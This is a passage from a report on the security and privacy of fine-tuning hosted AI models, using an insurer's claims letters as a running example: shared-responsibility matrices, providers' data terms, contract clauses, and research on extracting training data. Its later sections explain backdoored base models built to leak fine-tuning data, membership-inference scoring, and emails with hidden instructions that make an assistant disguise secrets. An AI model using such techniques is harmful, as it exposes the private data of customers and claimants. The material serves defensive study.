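|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the data | Provider checks its training data; insurer checks what staff enter | Insurer checks the letters it uploads | Customer |
| Access to the tuned model | Provider controls any tuned model; insurer manages staff accounts | Insurer decides who may use it; provider enforces that and guards the files | Customer manages access keys; no row for the tuned weights |
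| Testing after training | Provider | Insurer does the work; "model provider" is accountable, whoever that is | No row |
| Patching | Provider | Provider patches the platform; insurer patches its application and adopts new versions | Provider for base model and runtime; customer for its own code |
| Logging | Provider keeps logs; insurer reviews usage | Provider logs the platform; insurer logs its application and reviews access | No row |
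| Incident response | Both | Both, and insurer must also fix its own application | Both |

Checking the data and testing are the responsibilities that most clearly pass to the insurer. Only the insurer knows whether a letter contains an old mistake or a diagnosis that should not have been in the file.

Patching is easier to overlook. Google Cloud releases new versions of the prebuilt software for its AI platform as it finds vulnerabilities, but customers must make sure they are using the latest version. A customer that assumes Google applies these updates automatically could run vulnerable software for months. When the base model changes, an adapter trained for the old weights will usually need retraining. The insurer would then have to repeat its tests, because fine-tuning can change how a model behaves.

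Logging and incident response require both the insurer and the provider throughout. The insurer's logs can show which employee requested a letter, but not whether an engineer at the provider opened the training file. The insurer can switch off its drafting tool within minutes, but only the provider can find out whether another customer's request reached the adapter.

### Nscale's matrix and its gaps

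Of the 17 controls Nscale lists for fine-tuning, six belong to the customer, three are shared and eight are Nscale's. The customer is responsible for the training data and the job's settings, and Nscale for the machines and software that run the job. Nscale says it divides them this way because it cannot see the substance of the customer's decisions.

Nscale's approach follows CoSAI's principle better than CoSAI's own row on fine-tuning does. Nscale divides fine-tuning into parts and assigns each part to whoever controls it, rather than holding the model developer responsible for a job it knows nothing about.

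No row covers testing the tuned model, protecting its weights or logging who used it. Responsibility for deletion is also unclear, because the customer is responsible for "data retention & privacy" while Nscale is responsible for "dataset storage & integrity". If the insurer deleted its letters and a copy remained on Nscale's disks, each could say the other was responsible for deleting it. The insurer should settle this with Nscale before uploading anything.

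Other providers divide the work differently. The *Shared Responsibility Model* from GreenNode, another AI cloud company, lists "Model Tuning" as shared but gives monitoring and incident response to the provider. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* says in one passage that Microsoft shares responsibility for tuning on its AI platforms, and a few paragraphs later that customers on those platforms "own" the design and implementation of models, including fine-tuning. Both statements could be true if the first refers to the tuning infrastructure and the second to decisions about how to tune, but the page doesn't explain this. Calling a task "shared" is of little use to a customer unless someone writes down which parts each side handles.

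### Who can test a model that nobody fully sees?

The rule of one accountable party is hard to apply to testing a tuned model, because neither side can test it well alone. The insurer knows what a good claims letter looks like, and it can type the opening of a real letter to see whether the model completes it with the claimant's details. But it can't inspect the weights. The provider can, so it could look for signs of tampering or measure whether the model predicts the training letters suspiciously well. However, the provider doesn't know the insurer's business, and it may have promised that its staff won't read the letters. If the model mentions a Mr. Harris with a broken hip, the provider's tester may not be able to tell whether he is real.

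The Cloud Security Alliance's controls leave customers out of most of this work. Its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) lists the control on analyzing attacks against a model as "Not Applicable" to customers. It lists the control on hardening the model against attacks the same way, on the grounds that the customer neither trains the model nor has access to it. Only half of that reasoning holds for the insurer, which can't reach the weights but whose letters and settings shaped the training. The insurer could argue that it also fills one of the alliance's other roles. The controls would then apply to it, but it still couldn't carry them all out.

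One way to keep CoSAI's rule of one accountable party per task is to split the test. The provider could run its standard safety tests on both the base model and the tuned model, and be accountable for the accuracy of the results. The insurer could write prompts based on real claims, and be accountable for judging the replies and for the decision to deploy the model.

I think this works, but only if the insurer receives the provider's results before it decides, because otherwise it would be responsible for a risk it couldn't assess. The insurer may also need permission to test its own model by attacking it. Microsoft, for instance, forbids customers of its Copilot assistant from intentionally circumventing safety filters, and a similar rule on a fine-tuning platform could rule out the most useful tests.

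CoSAI itself doesn't always follow the rule. For the most autonomous agents, it gives the agent platform and the application developer "shared accountability" for the agent's behavior. Its list of required evidence also names two accountable parties for each of three layers, though this may be consistent with the rule, since a layer contains several components.

The Cloud Security Alliance handles duties that involve every party differently. It makes all parties responsible for incident response plans and for logging inputs and outputs, then adds tasks for particular roles. For example, customers should rehearse incidents jointly with their providers. This is more realistic than naming a single owner for the whole duty, but each party can more easily assume that another is doing the work. A sensible contract would combine the two approaches by dividing joint duties into named tasks.

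### Who wrote it and whom it binds

Google's security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) presented the coalition as a new industry forum in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*. Any developer can join its technical work, but member organizations fund it. CoSAI (2026) credits contributions to the framework from Cisco, ServiceNow, Intel, Meta, Anthropic and IBM, among others, and the reviewers included employees of Google and Amazon. These companies sell AI or the equipment and software used with it. No hospital, insurer or public body appears among the listed affiliations, although several contributors gave only a personal address.

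Read literally, the framework's row on fine-tuning pushes duties onto the provider, though a customer might therefore expect the opposite. The framework shifts duties onto customers more visibly on platforms, where the provider supplies only "basic guardrails" and the customer has to build the application's safety systems.

The framework is not binding, so a provider can endorse it publicly and still refuse every duty in it. OASIS, the standards body that hosts the coalition, publishes it as a "Non-Standards Track" document, with a disclaimer that it may not represent the views of every member. CoSAI also states that the framework sets no consequences for failure and leaves those to laws, contracts and internal policies.

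Customers can still use it in negotiations. CoSAI recommends adding responsibility matrices to contracts and gives examples of the minimum evidence to require. A platform provider should supply a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a summary of penetration tests (authorized attempts to break in) and commitments on handling incidents. A model developer should supply documentation of the model and its training data, along with the results of attack tests. The insurer would have to add its own items for the tuned model, starting with test results and a record of who has had access to the adapter.

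The insurer has good reason to insist on a written division of responsibility. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, which had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's policy on bereavement fares. A claimant who receives a harmful letter will probably turn to the insurer too, whichever company caused the fault. The insurer will find it much easier to recover the cost from its provider if the contract specifies who was responsible for preventing the fault.

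## What fine-tuning services promise about uploaded data

Small customers rarely negotiate a contract with an AI provider, so its published terms determine what it owes them. This section compares five fine-tuning services: OpenAI's, Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Thinking Machines' Tinker. All five promise not to train the provider's own models on a customer's files without permission. They differ on how long they keep the files and whether the customer can take the tuned model elsewhere.

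Providers revise these terms often. The OpenAI and Tinker terms below date from 2026 except where noted. The AWS and Google terms and most of Microsoft's date from 2025, so a buyer should check them against the providers' current pages.

### Training on the customer's files

According to its data guide as of November 2026, OpenAI has not, since March 1, 2023, trained on data sent through its API (the interface customers' programs use to reach its models) unless the customer opts in. *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention*, from ConductAtlas, a service that monitors online terms, quotes a further promise OpenAI made in July 2026 that tuned models are "never served to or shared with other customers or used to train other models." Without the last part of that promise, a provider could still learn from the insurer's letters indirectly, by training a new model on the tuned model's answers.

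The other four make similar promises. A 2024 copy of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* states that tuned models are for the customer's exclusive use. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own machines, separately from OpenAI's services, so an insurer that tunes GPT-4.1 on Foundry sends its letters to Microsoft, not OpenAI. AWS likewise gives the developers of the models on Bedrock no access to customers' data. Google's service terms bar it from training on customer data without permission. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) states that customers own their content and that "we never train on it."

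A customer can't verify these promises from outside, but it can check its own settings. OpenAI's record of each fine-tuning job has a field named "shared_with_openai", which is false in the example in OpenAI's guide. The field seems to record whether the customer agreed to share the job's data, so the customer could use it to find out if an employee opted in by mistake.

### How long the files stay and who can read them

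By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days in the logs it uses to detect abuse, or longer if the law or a safety concern requires it. It keeps training files until the customer deletes them, unless the customer sets an expiry date when uploading them. This takes one extra line of code, but the expiry date is blank in OpenAI's own example of an upload. If the insurer doesn't set one and the employee who ran the job leaves, all 40,000 letters could still be on OpenAI's disks years later.

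Customers with strict privacy requirements can apply to OpenAI for "zero data retention", which keeps their prompts and answers out of the abuse logs. Fine-tuning isn't eligible, so OpenAI may still hold the training file and the job's records even when the customer has zero retention switched on. A security team with this approval could easily assume that it covers fine-tuning too.

Bedrock's arrangement is better for the customer. Bedrock reads the training file from the customer's own AWS storage, and AWS says in its documentation that Bedrock keeps none of it once the job is complete. Vertex AI also reads training files from the customer's own cloud storage. Foundry keeps uploaded files with the customer's account until the customer deletes them.

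Tinker works differently because the customer's program controls the training and sends Tinker the examples as it runs. Thinking Machines Lab says the data and the training process "stay under your control", but the examples still have to reach its machines. Tinker saves a checkpoint only when the customer's program requests one, so the customer decides how many copies of the tuned model exist. The post's privacy section doesn't specify how long Tinker keeps the examples.

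The providers are vaguer about which of their employees can read customers' data. OpenAI offers some approved customers an arrangement under which nobody reads their logs unless the law requires it, which implies that people may read other customers' logs. Under another arrangement, staff may review content that OpenAI's software flags as likely to violate its policies. Neither arrangement covers fine-tuning. Microsoft and Google also let authorized employees review flagged prompts, with exemptions for some customers, while AWS describes its abuse detection as fully automated. These rules mostly concern prompts, so the insurer should ask specifically who can open a training file, and why.

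Tinker offers an audit log that customers can retrieve automatically. This would help the insurer see which of its own employees started a job. The insurer should ask whether the log also records access by Thinking Machines' staff, because that is much harder to learn any other way.

OpenAI offers regional storage for fine-tuning on four models, and customers need its approval and a contract amendment to choose a region outside the United States. In some regions, such as Australia and Canada, OpenAI stores the content locally but may process it elsewhere. Foundry's cheaper "global" training option may also move data out of the customer's region. A public body that must keep data in the country should therefore ask where the training runs.

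OpenAI, like AWS, lets customers encrypt stored content with keys they manage themselves, which gives customers some protection if a deletion fails. OpenAI doesn't support this for fine-tuning on images.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock | Vertex AI | Tinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of terms | 2026 | 2024 to 2026 | 2025 | 2025 | October 2026 |
| Trains its own models on uploads | Only if customer opts in | Only with permission | No | Only with permission | No |
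| Keeps training files | Until customer deletes them | Until customer deletes them | Not after the job | In customer's own storage | Customer should ask |
| Lets customer download the tuned model | No | No | No | Not for Gemini models | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a breach | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | "Without undue delay" | Customer should ask |

### Who owns the tuned model

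OpenAI (2026) tells business customers that custom models are "yours alone to use", which is a promise of exclusive use but not of ownership. Under the May 2025 version of its services agreement, customers keep ownership of their inputs and own the outputs, while OpenAI keeps all rights in the service itself. A tuned model doesn't fit neatly into either the customer's content or OpenAI's service. ConductAtlas records that the terms of January 1, 2026 still give customers a limited right to use the service.

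In practice, being able to download a model's weights matters more than owning them. OpenAI, Microsoft and AWS don't release the weights of these models, so a customer that owned its adapter still couldn't run it anywhere else. An adapter also needs its base model, which in OpenAI's case nobody else can freely obtain. Tinker's base models have public weights, so a customer can download its adapter and run it on its own machines or with another provider.

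If the insurer downloaded the adapter, however, it would itself have to protect a file that may contain parts of its claims letters. A small company with weak security might be safer leaving the adapter with the provider.

### What deletion covers

In its data processing addendum, in force since January 2026, OpenAI (2025) promises to return or delete "Customer Data, and existing copies" when the contract ends, if the customer tells it to. The 2025 services agreement gave OpenAI 30 days after termination to delete customer content, with exceptions for legal duties and abuse. Neither clause mentions adapters or checkpoints. The addendum defines customer data as personal data, so a provider could argue that an adapter doesn't qualify because it is only a set of numbers.

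That argument is weak, because a tuned model can repeat examples from its training data even after the provider has deleted the file. AWS warns Bedrock customers about this and advises those who have trained on confidential data by mistake to delete the model, filter the data and train again. The insurer should therefore ask its provider to treat every checkpoint as a copy of the letters.

Deletion can also be slow. Google can take up to 180 days to carry out a customer's deletion request. Microsoft keeps data for 90 days after a subscription ends and then has another 90 days to delete it. Some delay is reasonable, since backups are hard to edit and customers sometimes delete things by accident. But the insurer shouldn't tell a claimant that the data is gone on the day it requests deletion.

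The insurer should also read the addendum's description of the data customers will send. OpenAI's form is written for customers who send no sensitive data except what a user includes "unexpectedly". The insurer already knows that some of its letters contain diagnoses, so it should remove these or get the description changed. Otherwise, its contract will misdescribe the data it uploads. Under the 2025 agreement, US customers also needed a separate healthcare addendum before they could send protected health information.

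### Reporting a breach

OpenAI will report a breach of personal data "without undue delay after becoming aware" of it. Microsoft, AWS and Google use almost the same words, which resemble those of European data protection law. The phrase doesn't specify a number of hours, so a customer would struggle to prove that a provider was late. The customer may have its own deadlines for notifying others, and it can't start preparing those notices until it hears from the provider.

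OpenAI demands more when it is the buyer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) requires suppliers to report any actual or suspected incident within 48 hours. Suppliers must also provide audit logs on request, link each privileged action to a named person, and warn OpenAI before any material change that could affect the security of its data. OpenAI may inspect a supplier's records and facilities during the contract and for a year afterwards. OpenAI's *Professional Services Security Measures* also requires subcontractors that store customer data to file a plan naming the storage locations, retention periods and deletion process.

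OpenAI's own customers get much less. They may audit OpenAI once a year at their own expense, and only as far as data protection law requires. Where the law permits, OpenAI can send a summary of its audit reports instead. The need to protect other customers partly explains this difference, but not the missing deadline. Sending an email within 48 hours takes little effort, and OpenAI evidently thinks it fair to ask this of much smaller companies.

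The 2025 agreement also capped each side's total liability at what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If the insurer had paid $20,000 in that period and lost $2 million in a breach, it could usually have recovered at most 1% of its loss. OpenAI accepted no liability for beta services, which it said had not gone through the same security measures and audits. A customer should therefore check whether its provider labels fine-tuning a beta.

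### OpenAI closes fine-tuning

On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organizations that had never run one. On July 2, it also turned away organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. A customer who posted the announcement in OpenAI's forum (*OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*) guessed that the company wanted to save money.

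OpenAI promised to keep existing tuned models running until it retired their base models, but it has been retiring base models quickly. An August copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to stop on October 23. Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era* that OpenAI had switched off older versions of GPT-4 and o1 on that date.

On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, on January 14, 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned website owners that their software might depend on one of these models without their knowing it. OpenAI offers fine-tuning with regional storage only for these four models. A model that a customer fine-tunes on January 6, the last day for new jobs, will work for eight days.

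OpenAI gave customers of these four models three months' notice. On the same page, it promises at least six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement, but it cites no such concerns here. It gave GPT-5 customers the full six months. A published notice period is therefore not fully reliable, and a customer that depends on one should get it into a signed contract.

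All this may look like an ordinary inconvenience of buying software, but it affects security in three ways.

First, a customer that still wants a tuned model must upload its sensitive data to another provider and train again. For a while, two companies will hold the data, and the customer has to judge the second one's security in a hurry.

In a February post on its Foundry blog, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft invited these customers to move their training data to Foundry and reuse their existing OpenAI code. Microsoft planned to run tuned GPT-4o models until March 31, 2027, and tuned GPT-4.1 models for a year after it stops training them. But new customers had to start tuning GPT-4o on Foundry by March 31, 2026, five weeks before OpenAI announced the closure. GPT-4.1 was the better option for anyone who arrived later, though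 they would still have to plan another move.

Some customers should ask whether they still need fine-tuning. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for all four models. A newer model might write acceptable claims letters from good instructions and three or four anonymized examples. The insurer would then have no adapter to protect or training file to delete.

Second, the customer has to repeat its tests on the new model. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals tool, which customers used to store and run tests, to shut down on November 30, so customers who kept their only copy of the tests there had to move them too. The insurer should keep its tests on its own machines from the start and run them on the old and new models while both still work.

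Third, the customer has to confirm deletion. OpenAI defines "shutdown" to mean that a model no longer accepts requests. The definition doesn't cover erasure, so tuned weights could remain in storage after January 14. The customer couldn't tell, because it could no longer prompt the model. The customer should delete the training and validation files itself, delete the tuned model and its checkpoints while the controls still work, and then ask OpenAI to confirm in writing that no copies remain.

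### When the US government is the buyer

The US government sets its own terms for buying AI. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-22, which covers solicitations from about October 2025 onward, except those for national security systems. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data, or the outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum also directs agencies to avoid dependence on one vendor, for example with terms on moving data and models elsewhere, and to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features.

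The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can use, proposed a more detailed AI clause in March 2026. It would forbid contractors to train on government data, give the government ownership of custom work, and require contractors to report incidents within 72 hours. It would also hold contractors responsible for the companies that supply their models. This addresses a gap, because agencies often buy AI through a reseller that has no control over the model. But a small reseller may find it hard to impose such terms on a large developer. Because a proposed clause is not binding, agencies should check which text is in their own contracts.

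The ban on training requires little change from providers that already promise the same to business customers. The other terms require more, and at least one provider's standard contract hardly reflects them. OpenAI's services agreement for GSA contracts keeps the customer's ordinary non-exclusive right to use the service, and the rule that a customer has five business days to act if an update materially reduces what the service can do. An agency that wants stronger protection has to add it to the contract.

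An ordinary customer can ask for the parts of these terms that are easy for a provider to grant, such as a ban on training that covers outputs as well as inputs, notice of new features, and the return of its data in a usable format. A fixed deadline for reporting breaches is also worth requesting, although a provider may refuse a small customer. Ownership of the tuned model and the right to inspect the provider depend much more on buying power. Even the government can't use an adapter without its base model. A customer that wants to run its tuned model without the provider should choose a base model with public weights before it uploads anything, when it has the most choice.

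### Clauses that would close the gaps

A customer could put these to any provider:

1. The provider will not train any other model on our files, our prompts or our tuned model's answers.
2. "Our data" includes the uploaded files, the adapter, every checkpoint and any records needed to resume training.
3. The provider will delete our training files within 30 days after each job ends, unless we ask it to keep them.
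4. When we leave, the provider will delete all our data, including backups, by a stated date and confirm this in writing.
5. The provider will store and process our data only in the countries and with the subprocessors that the contract names.
6. The provider's staff will open our files only for reasons that the contract lists, and the provider will tell us who opened them and when.
7. The provider will report any actual or suspected breach affecting our data within 48 hours.
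8. The provider will keep our tuned model running for at least six months after it tells us that the base model will retire.
9. If the base model's weights are public, we may download our adapter at any time.
10. We may test our own tuned model for leaks and unsafe behavior without breaking the provider's rules.

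## Experiments that recover training data from tuned models

A customer whose contract counts every checkpoint as "our data" is assuming that someone could recover the letters from a tuned model. Researchers have tested this by training models on known records and then attacking them. Under conditions that favored leakage, they recovered most of the private details they had planted, using only ordinary prompts. A tuned model therefore needs about as much protection as the files used to tune it, although how much it leaks varies a lot with the data and the training method.

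### Why small data sets leak more

Each training step adjusts the model's weights to make the text in that step more probable. When a sentence appears only once among the trillions of tokens used to train a base model, later steps mostly overwrite its effect. A fine-tuning job goes through one small file several times, so it repeats the adjustment for each sentence.

*FictionalQA* (2025) demonstrates memorization with invented documents, which no model could have seen before. At the start, models could complete almost none of them word for word. With repeated training, the models began to reproduce the documents' last 50 tokens exactly, while the rate of exact completion stayed near zero for similar documents kept out of the training.

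Attackers can exploit memorization in two ways. In extraction, they get the model to output something from its training data, for example by typing "Please call Mr. Harris on" and letting the model complete the phone number. In membership inference, they already have a text and try to determine whether the model was trained on it. A positive answer can be harmful by itself, since it may confirm that a particular person made a claim.

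Membership inference largely fails on base large language models, as a provider might point out. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) ran five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters. They scored each attack by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random training text above a random unseen one. Guessing scores 0.5, and in most subject areas no attack reached 0.6.

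However, Duan and colleagues attribute this largely to enormous data sets and training that passes through the data about once. The insurer's tuning used only 40,000 letters and passed through them three times. Duan and colleagues' attacks worked better on models trained with more passes.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, found the same with an attack that needs far more compute. They trained over 4,000 comparison models, and the attack's AUC still stayed below 0.7 under normal pretraining conditions. But when they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

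### Phone numbers from ordinary prompts

The insurer should worry most about an attack that needs no special access. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) assumed an attacker who can only type prompts and read answers, and who knows the text just before a private detail.

The researchers trained adapters for four small models (1 to 2 billion parameters), making three passes over about 83,000 examples. The examples included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The researchers then gave each model the text that came before an address or number and checked whether it produced the correct one.

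The models revealed far more of the details that were repeated more often in the training file. Llama 3.2 1B revealed 16.4% of the details that appeared five times, 64.4% of those that appeared ten times and 94.7% of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma 2 2B revealed 88.1% at ten appearances, while Gemma 3 1B revealed almost nothing until twenty and 61.7% at fifty. To rule out the possibility that some details were easier to guess, Noor and colleagues also trained Gemma 2 repeatedly on the same 50 details. It revealed none of them when they appeared once in the file, 36% when they appeared five times and 98% when they appeared fifty times.

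Google trained the fourth model, VaultGemma, from scratch with a formal privacy guarantee that covers its pretraining data but not the data a customer uses for fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the model revealed 45.8% of the details that appeared fifty times in the fine-tuning data.

Most claimants' phone numbers probably appear in the insurer's file only a few times. But someone with a long dispute might have a dozen letters, and a doctor or lawyer who handles many claims could appear in hundreds. Removing duplicate letters wouldn't remove the repeated phone numbers, because the letters themselves are all different.

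The insurer's rates could be higher or lower than these. The experiment probably made extraction easier by repeating whole examples, so each number always followed the same words, whereas the wording of real letters varies. But larger models tend to memorize more, and the insurer's model has 70 billion parameters.

Other kinds of models show the same basic effect. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested LLaDA-8B, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text, by training it for five passes on emails from the energy company Enron. The precision of the attacks (the share of their output that was genuine) was near zero before this training and between 18% and 35% afterwards.

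### Was this letter in the file?

Membership inference against tuned models has improved a lot, at least for attackers who can see more than the model's text output. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) assumes an attacker who can read the probability the tuned model gives to each token and can also run the base model.

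The attacker runs a candidate letter through both models and looks only at the places where the tuned model's top guess is wrong. Training pushes hardest on mistakes, so a letter from the training file should leave its clearest traces there. At those places the attacker adds up how far the (logarithmic) probability of the correct token has risen since the base model, $P$, and how far it has fallen, $N$. The score is

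$$EZ = \frac{P}{N}$$

and a high score suggests that the letter was in the file.

Ilić and colleagues tested this on 20,000 news articles, half of which the model had trained on. They set the attack's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen articles, a level at which random guessing would catch 1% of the training articles. On Llama 2 7B with all its weights trained, the attack caught 99.0%. With a LoRA adapter it caught 17.6%, compared with 5.5% for the best earlier method.

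The insurer therefore has a privacy reason as well as a financial one to choose an adapter. But the privacy advantage shrinks as models grow. The same attack caught only 1.5% of training texts on an adapter for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. Ilić and colleagues tried only one adapter size. Training for fewer passes reduces the risk, but on a fully fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model, the attack still caught 54.1% of training texts after one pass, compared with 90.2% after three.

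Even at a rate of 17.6%, the attack's positive results are often unreliable. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 candidate letters, of which 10 were in the insurer's file. The attack would correctly flag about 2 and wrongly flag about 10, so most of its positive results would be false. A positive result would be much more convincing if the attacker already had strong reasons to suspect that the letter was in the file.

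Success at membership inference also doesn't mean that extraction will work. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be training data, and 713 of them were. Extracting even the easiest of these would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They tested a base model trained for one pass over its data, and a tuned model could be much easier to extract data from, but the two risks need separate tests.

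This attack needs the model's probabilities, which users of a drafting tool that shows only text cannot see. The provider already has them, and so would anyone who stole the stored adapter and ran it with the base model.

### Only people who may read everything

The insurer's own staff are well placed to extract data because they can use the model all day. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose that a person should be allowed to use a tuned model only if they are entitled to read every document used to tune it.

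The authors all work at Microsoft, which sells a product based on the rule, but their argument is easy to check. A filter can detect text that looks like a phone number, but it can't determine whether an answer came from a document that the user isn't allowed to open. It may also miss a paraphrase. For example, a model tuned on personnel files could explain the company's pay policy to someone outside the personnel department without quoting a line.

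Suppose the insurer has 300 people in claims and 25 in fraud. Both departments may read 34,000 of the letters, but only the fraud department may read the other 6,000, which come from fraud investigations. If the insurer trains on all 40,000, only the 25 people in fraud may use the model, and the claims staff who needed it may not. If it trains on the 34,000, all 325 may use the model, but it won't learn how to write to someone under investigation.

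Bhatt and colleagues suggest choosing the combination that gives the most pairs of one document and one permitted user. Training on everything gives 40,000 documents × 25 users, or 1 million pairs, and training on the shared letters gives 34,000 × 325, or about 11 million. The insurer should therefore build the model trained on the shared letters. It could train a second one for the fraud department, but it would have to pay for, test and protect both.

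Bhatt and colleagues apply the rule to everyone involved in an exchange, including the recipient of a drafted email, and they fall back on an untuned public model when the recipient is an outsider. No claimant is entitled to read other claimants' letters, so the rule, taken strictly, would stop the insurer from using its tuned model to write to claimants, even though it tuned the model for that purpose.

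An employee of the insurer who reads each draft would probably catch a stranger's phone number, but could easily approve a secret disguised as something innocent, such as a suggested meeting date. Bhatt and colleagues show that a malicious sender can make an assistant disguise secrets this way by hiding instructions in an email. It would be better to remove sensitive details from the training letters until the insurer would be happy to show any of them to any claimant, at which point the rule allows the tool.

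Permissions also change after training. Chandra (2025) says in *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning* that Microsoft's product keeps the access lists of the training documents and checks them against the list of people who can use the model. But according to Microsoft's administrator guide, written for a preview of the product, it records those permissions when tuning takes place. Retention and data loss rules for the original documents don't carry over to the training copy, and the owner can change who may use the tuned model at any time.

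If the insurer later moved 500 letters into a fraud investigation, claims staff might still be able to use a model trained on them. Bhatt and colleagues leave the problem of changing permissions to future work, so the insurer would have to recheck the lists itself every few months and retrain the model if they no longer match.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. The usual method caps the size of the adjustment that each example can make (clipping) and then adds random noise. Formally, take a training procedure $M$ and two data sets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible results,

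$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The term δ allows for a small chance that the limit fails, and Noor and colleagues set it at 1 in 100,000.

Ignoring δ, the formula means that seeing the model can multiply an attacker's odds by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. An attacker who starts with even odds that a letter was in the file can therefore end up at most

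$$\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{1+e^{\varepsilon}}$$

confident that it was. For ε = 1 this is 73%. For ε = 8 it is 99.97%, which is hardly a limit at all. A provider that advertises "differential privacy" without giving its ε has promised very little.

The customer also needs to know what counts as a record. If each letter is a record, a claimant with five letters gets much weaker protection, because the limits add up. Five letters at ε = 1 each give the claimant a combined ε of 5, which raises the attacker's maximum confidence from 73% to 99.3%. The provider can instead limit the combined influence of each person's letters, but this normally requires adding more noise or leaving out some letters. Bhatt and colleagues make a similar point about company secrets. A fraud department's methods may be spread over thousands of documents, and hiding all of them together would take so much noise that the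 model would be useless.

In practice, differential privacy works much better than these limits suggest. Noor and colleagues trained the same four models at ε = 5 and tried to extract all 800 details in three separate runs for each model. All 9,600 attempts failed, including 960 for details that appeared fifty times. At ε = 8 they also extracted nothing, and membership inference did no better than chance. The mathematics doesn't guarantee these results. For a detail that appears fifty times, the combined ε is 250, which makes the formal limit meaningless, so a cleverer attack might still succeed.

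Clipping without noise uses fewer resources, but it didn't reliably prevent leakage. With clipping, Llama 3.2 1B leaked almost nothing when the data appeared ten times, but everything when it appeared fifty times. At fifty appearances, Gemma 3 1B leaked more with clipping (83.3%) than without it (61.7%).

The noise reduces the model's quality, in some cases severely. The table shows Noor and colleagues' results on two tasks: sorting news into four topics, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Guessing would score about 25% on the first and 33% on the second.

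| Model | News topics, ordinary training | News topics, ε = 5 | Sentence logic, ordinary training | Sentence logic, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.9% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 90.1% | 83.3% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 89.6% | 74.7% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 88.7% | 47.8% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

These figures may exaggerate how much quality private training loses. To make the comparison fair, the researchers used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes for both kinds of training, but private training often does better with its own settings. The largest of the four models also lost the least, which is mildly encouraging for an insurer tuning a much larger one. The insurer should still expect to lose some quality, so it should probably remove names and phone numbers first and then decide whether the remaining data is sensitive enough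 to justify training with noise.

### Base models altered to capture data

Extraction gets much easier if the supplier of the base model has tampered with it. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a supplier could alter a model so that later fine-tuning stores some of the customer's examples in the weights, where the supplier can recover them. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in another paper called *Privacy Backdoors*, altered models to make membership inference more successful. *PreCurious* (2024) found that a specially prepared base model could remove the privacy advantage that adapters normally have, so an insurer that relies on LoRA for protection also relies on the base model not having been tampered with.

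The most worrying results come from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*. They altered Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples, and then tried to recover the training prompts as a supplier who could only send prompts to the finished model. They recovered up to 76.3% of the training prompts word for word, and up to 94.9% when they also knew the words the prompts began with. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, they recovered 39.6% of the prompts from the altered version and 9.1% from the original.

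A customer's usual quality tests wouldn't reveal the problem, because the altered models did about as well as the originals on general benchmarks, or slightly better. Training for more passes could make the leak worse. Differential privacy reduced the leak but also substantially lowered the models' quality.

The attack works because the training software trains the model to predict the prompts as well as the answers, which several open-source tools do by default. The insurer can ask its provider to train the model to predict only the answers, a simple change that should help protect the claim notes in its prompts from this attack. The defense is only partial because the letters are the answers, so the model still has to learn from them.

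The risk of such an attack also depends on who could carry it out. A company that both supplies the base model and runs the fine-tuning already has the insurer's uploaded files, so it gains little from tampering. The risk is greater when the insurer takes a base model from one company, tunes it with another, and opens the result to the public, because the base model's supplier can then send it prompts like anyone else. If the model is used in a drafting tool that only employees can reach, the supplier mostly can't do this.

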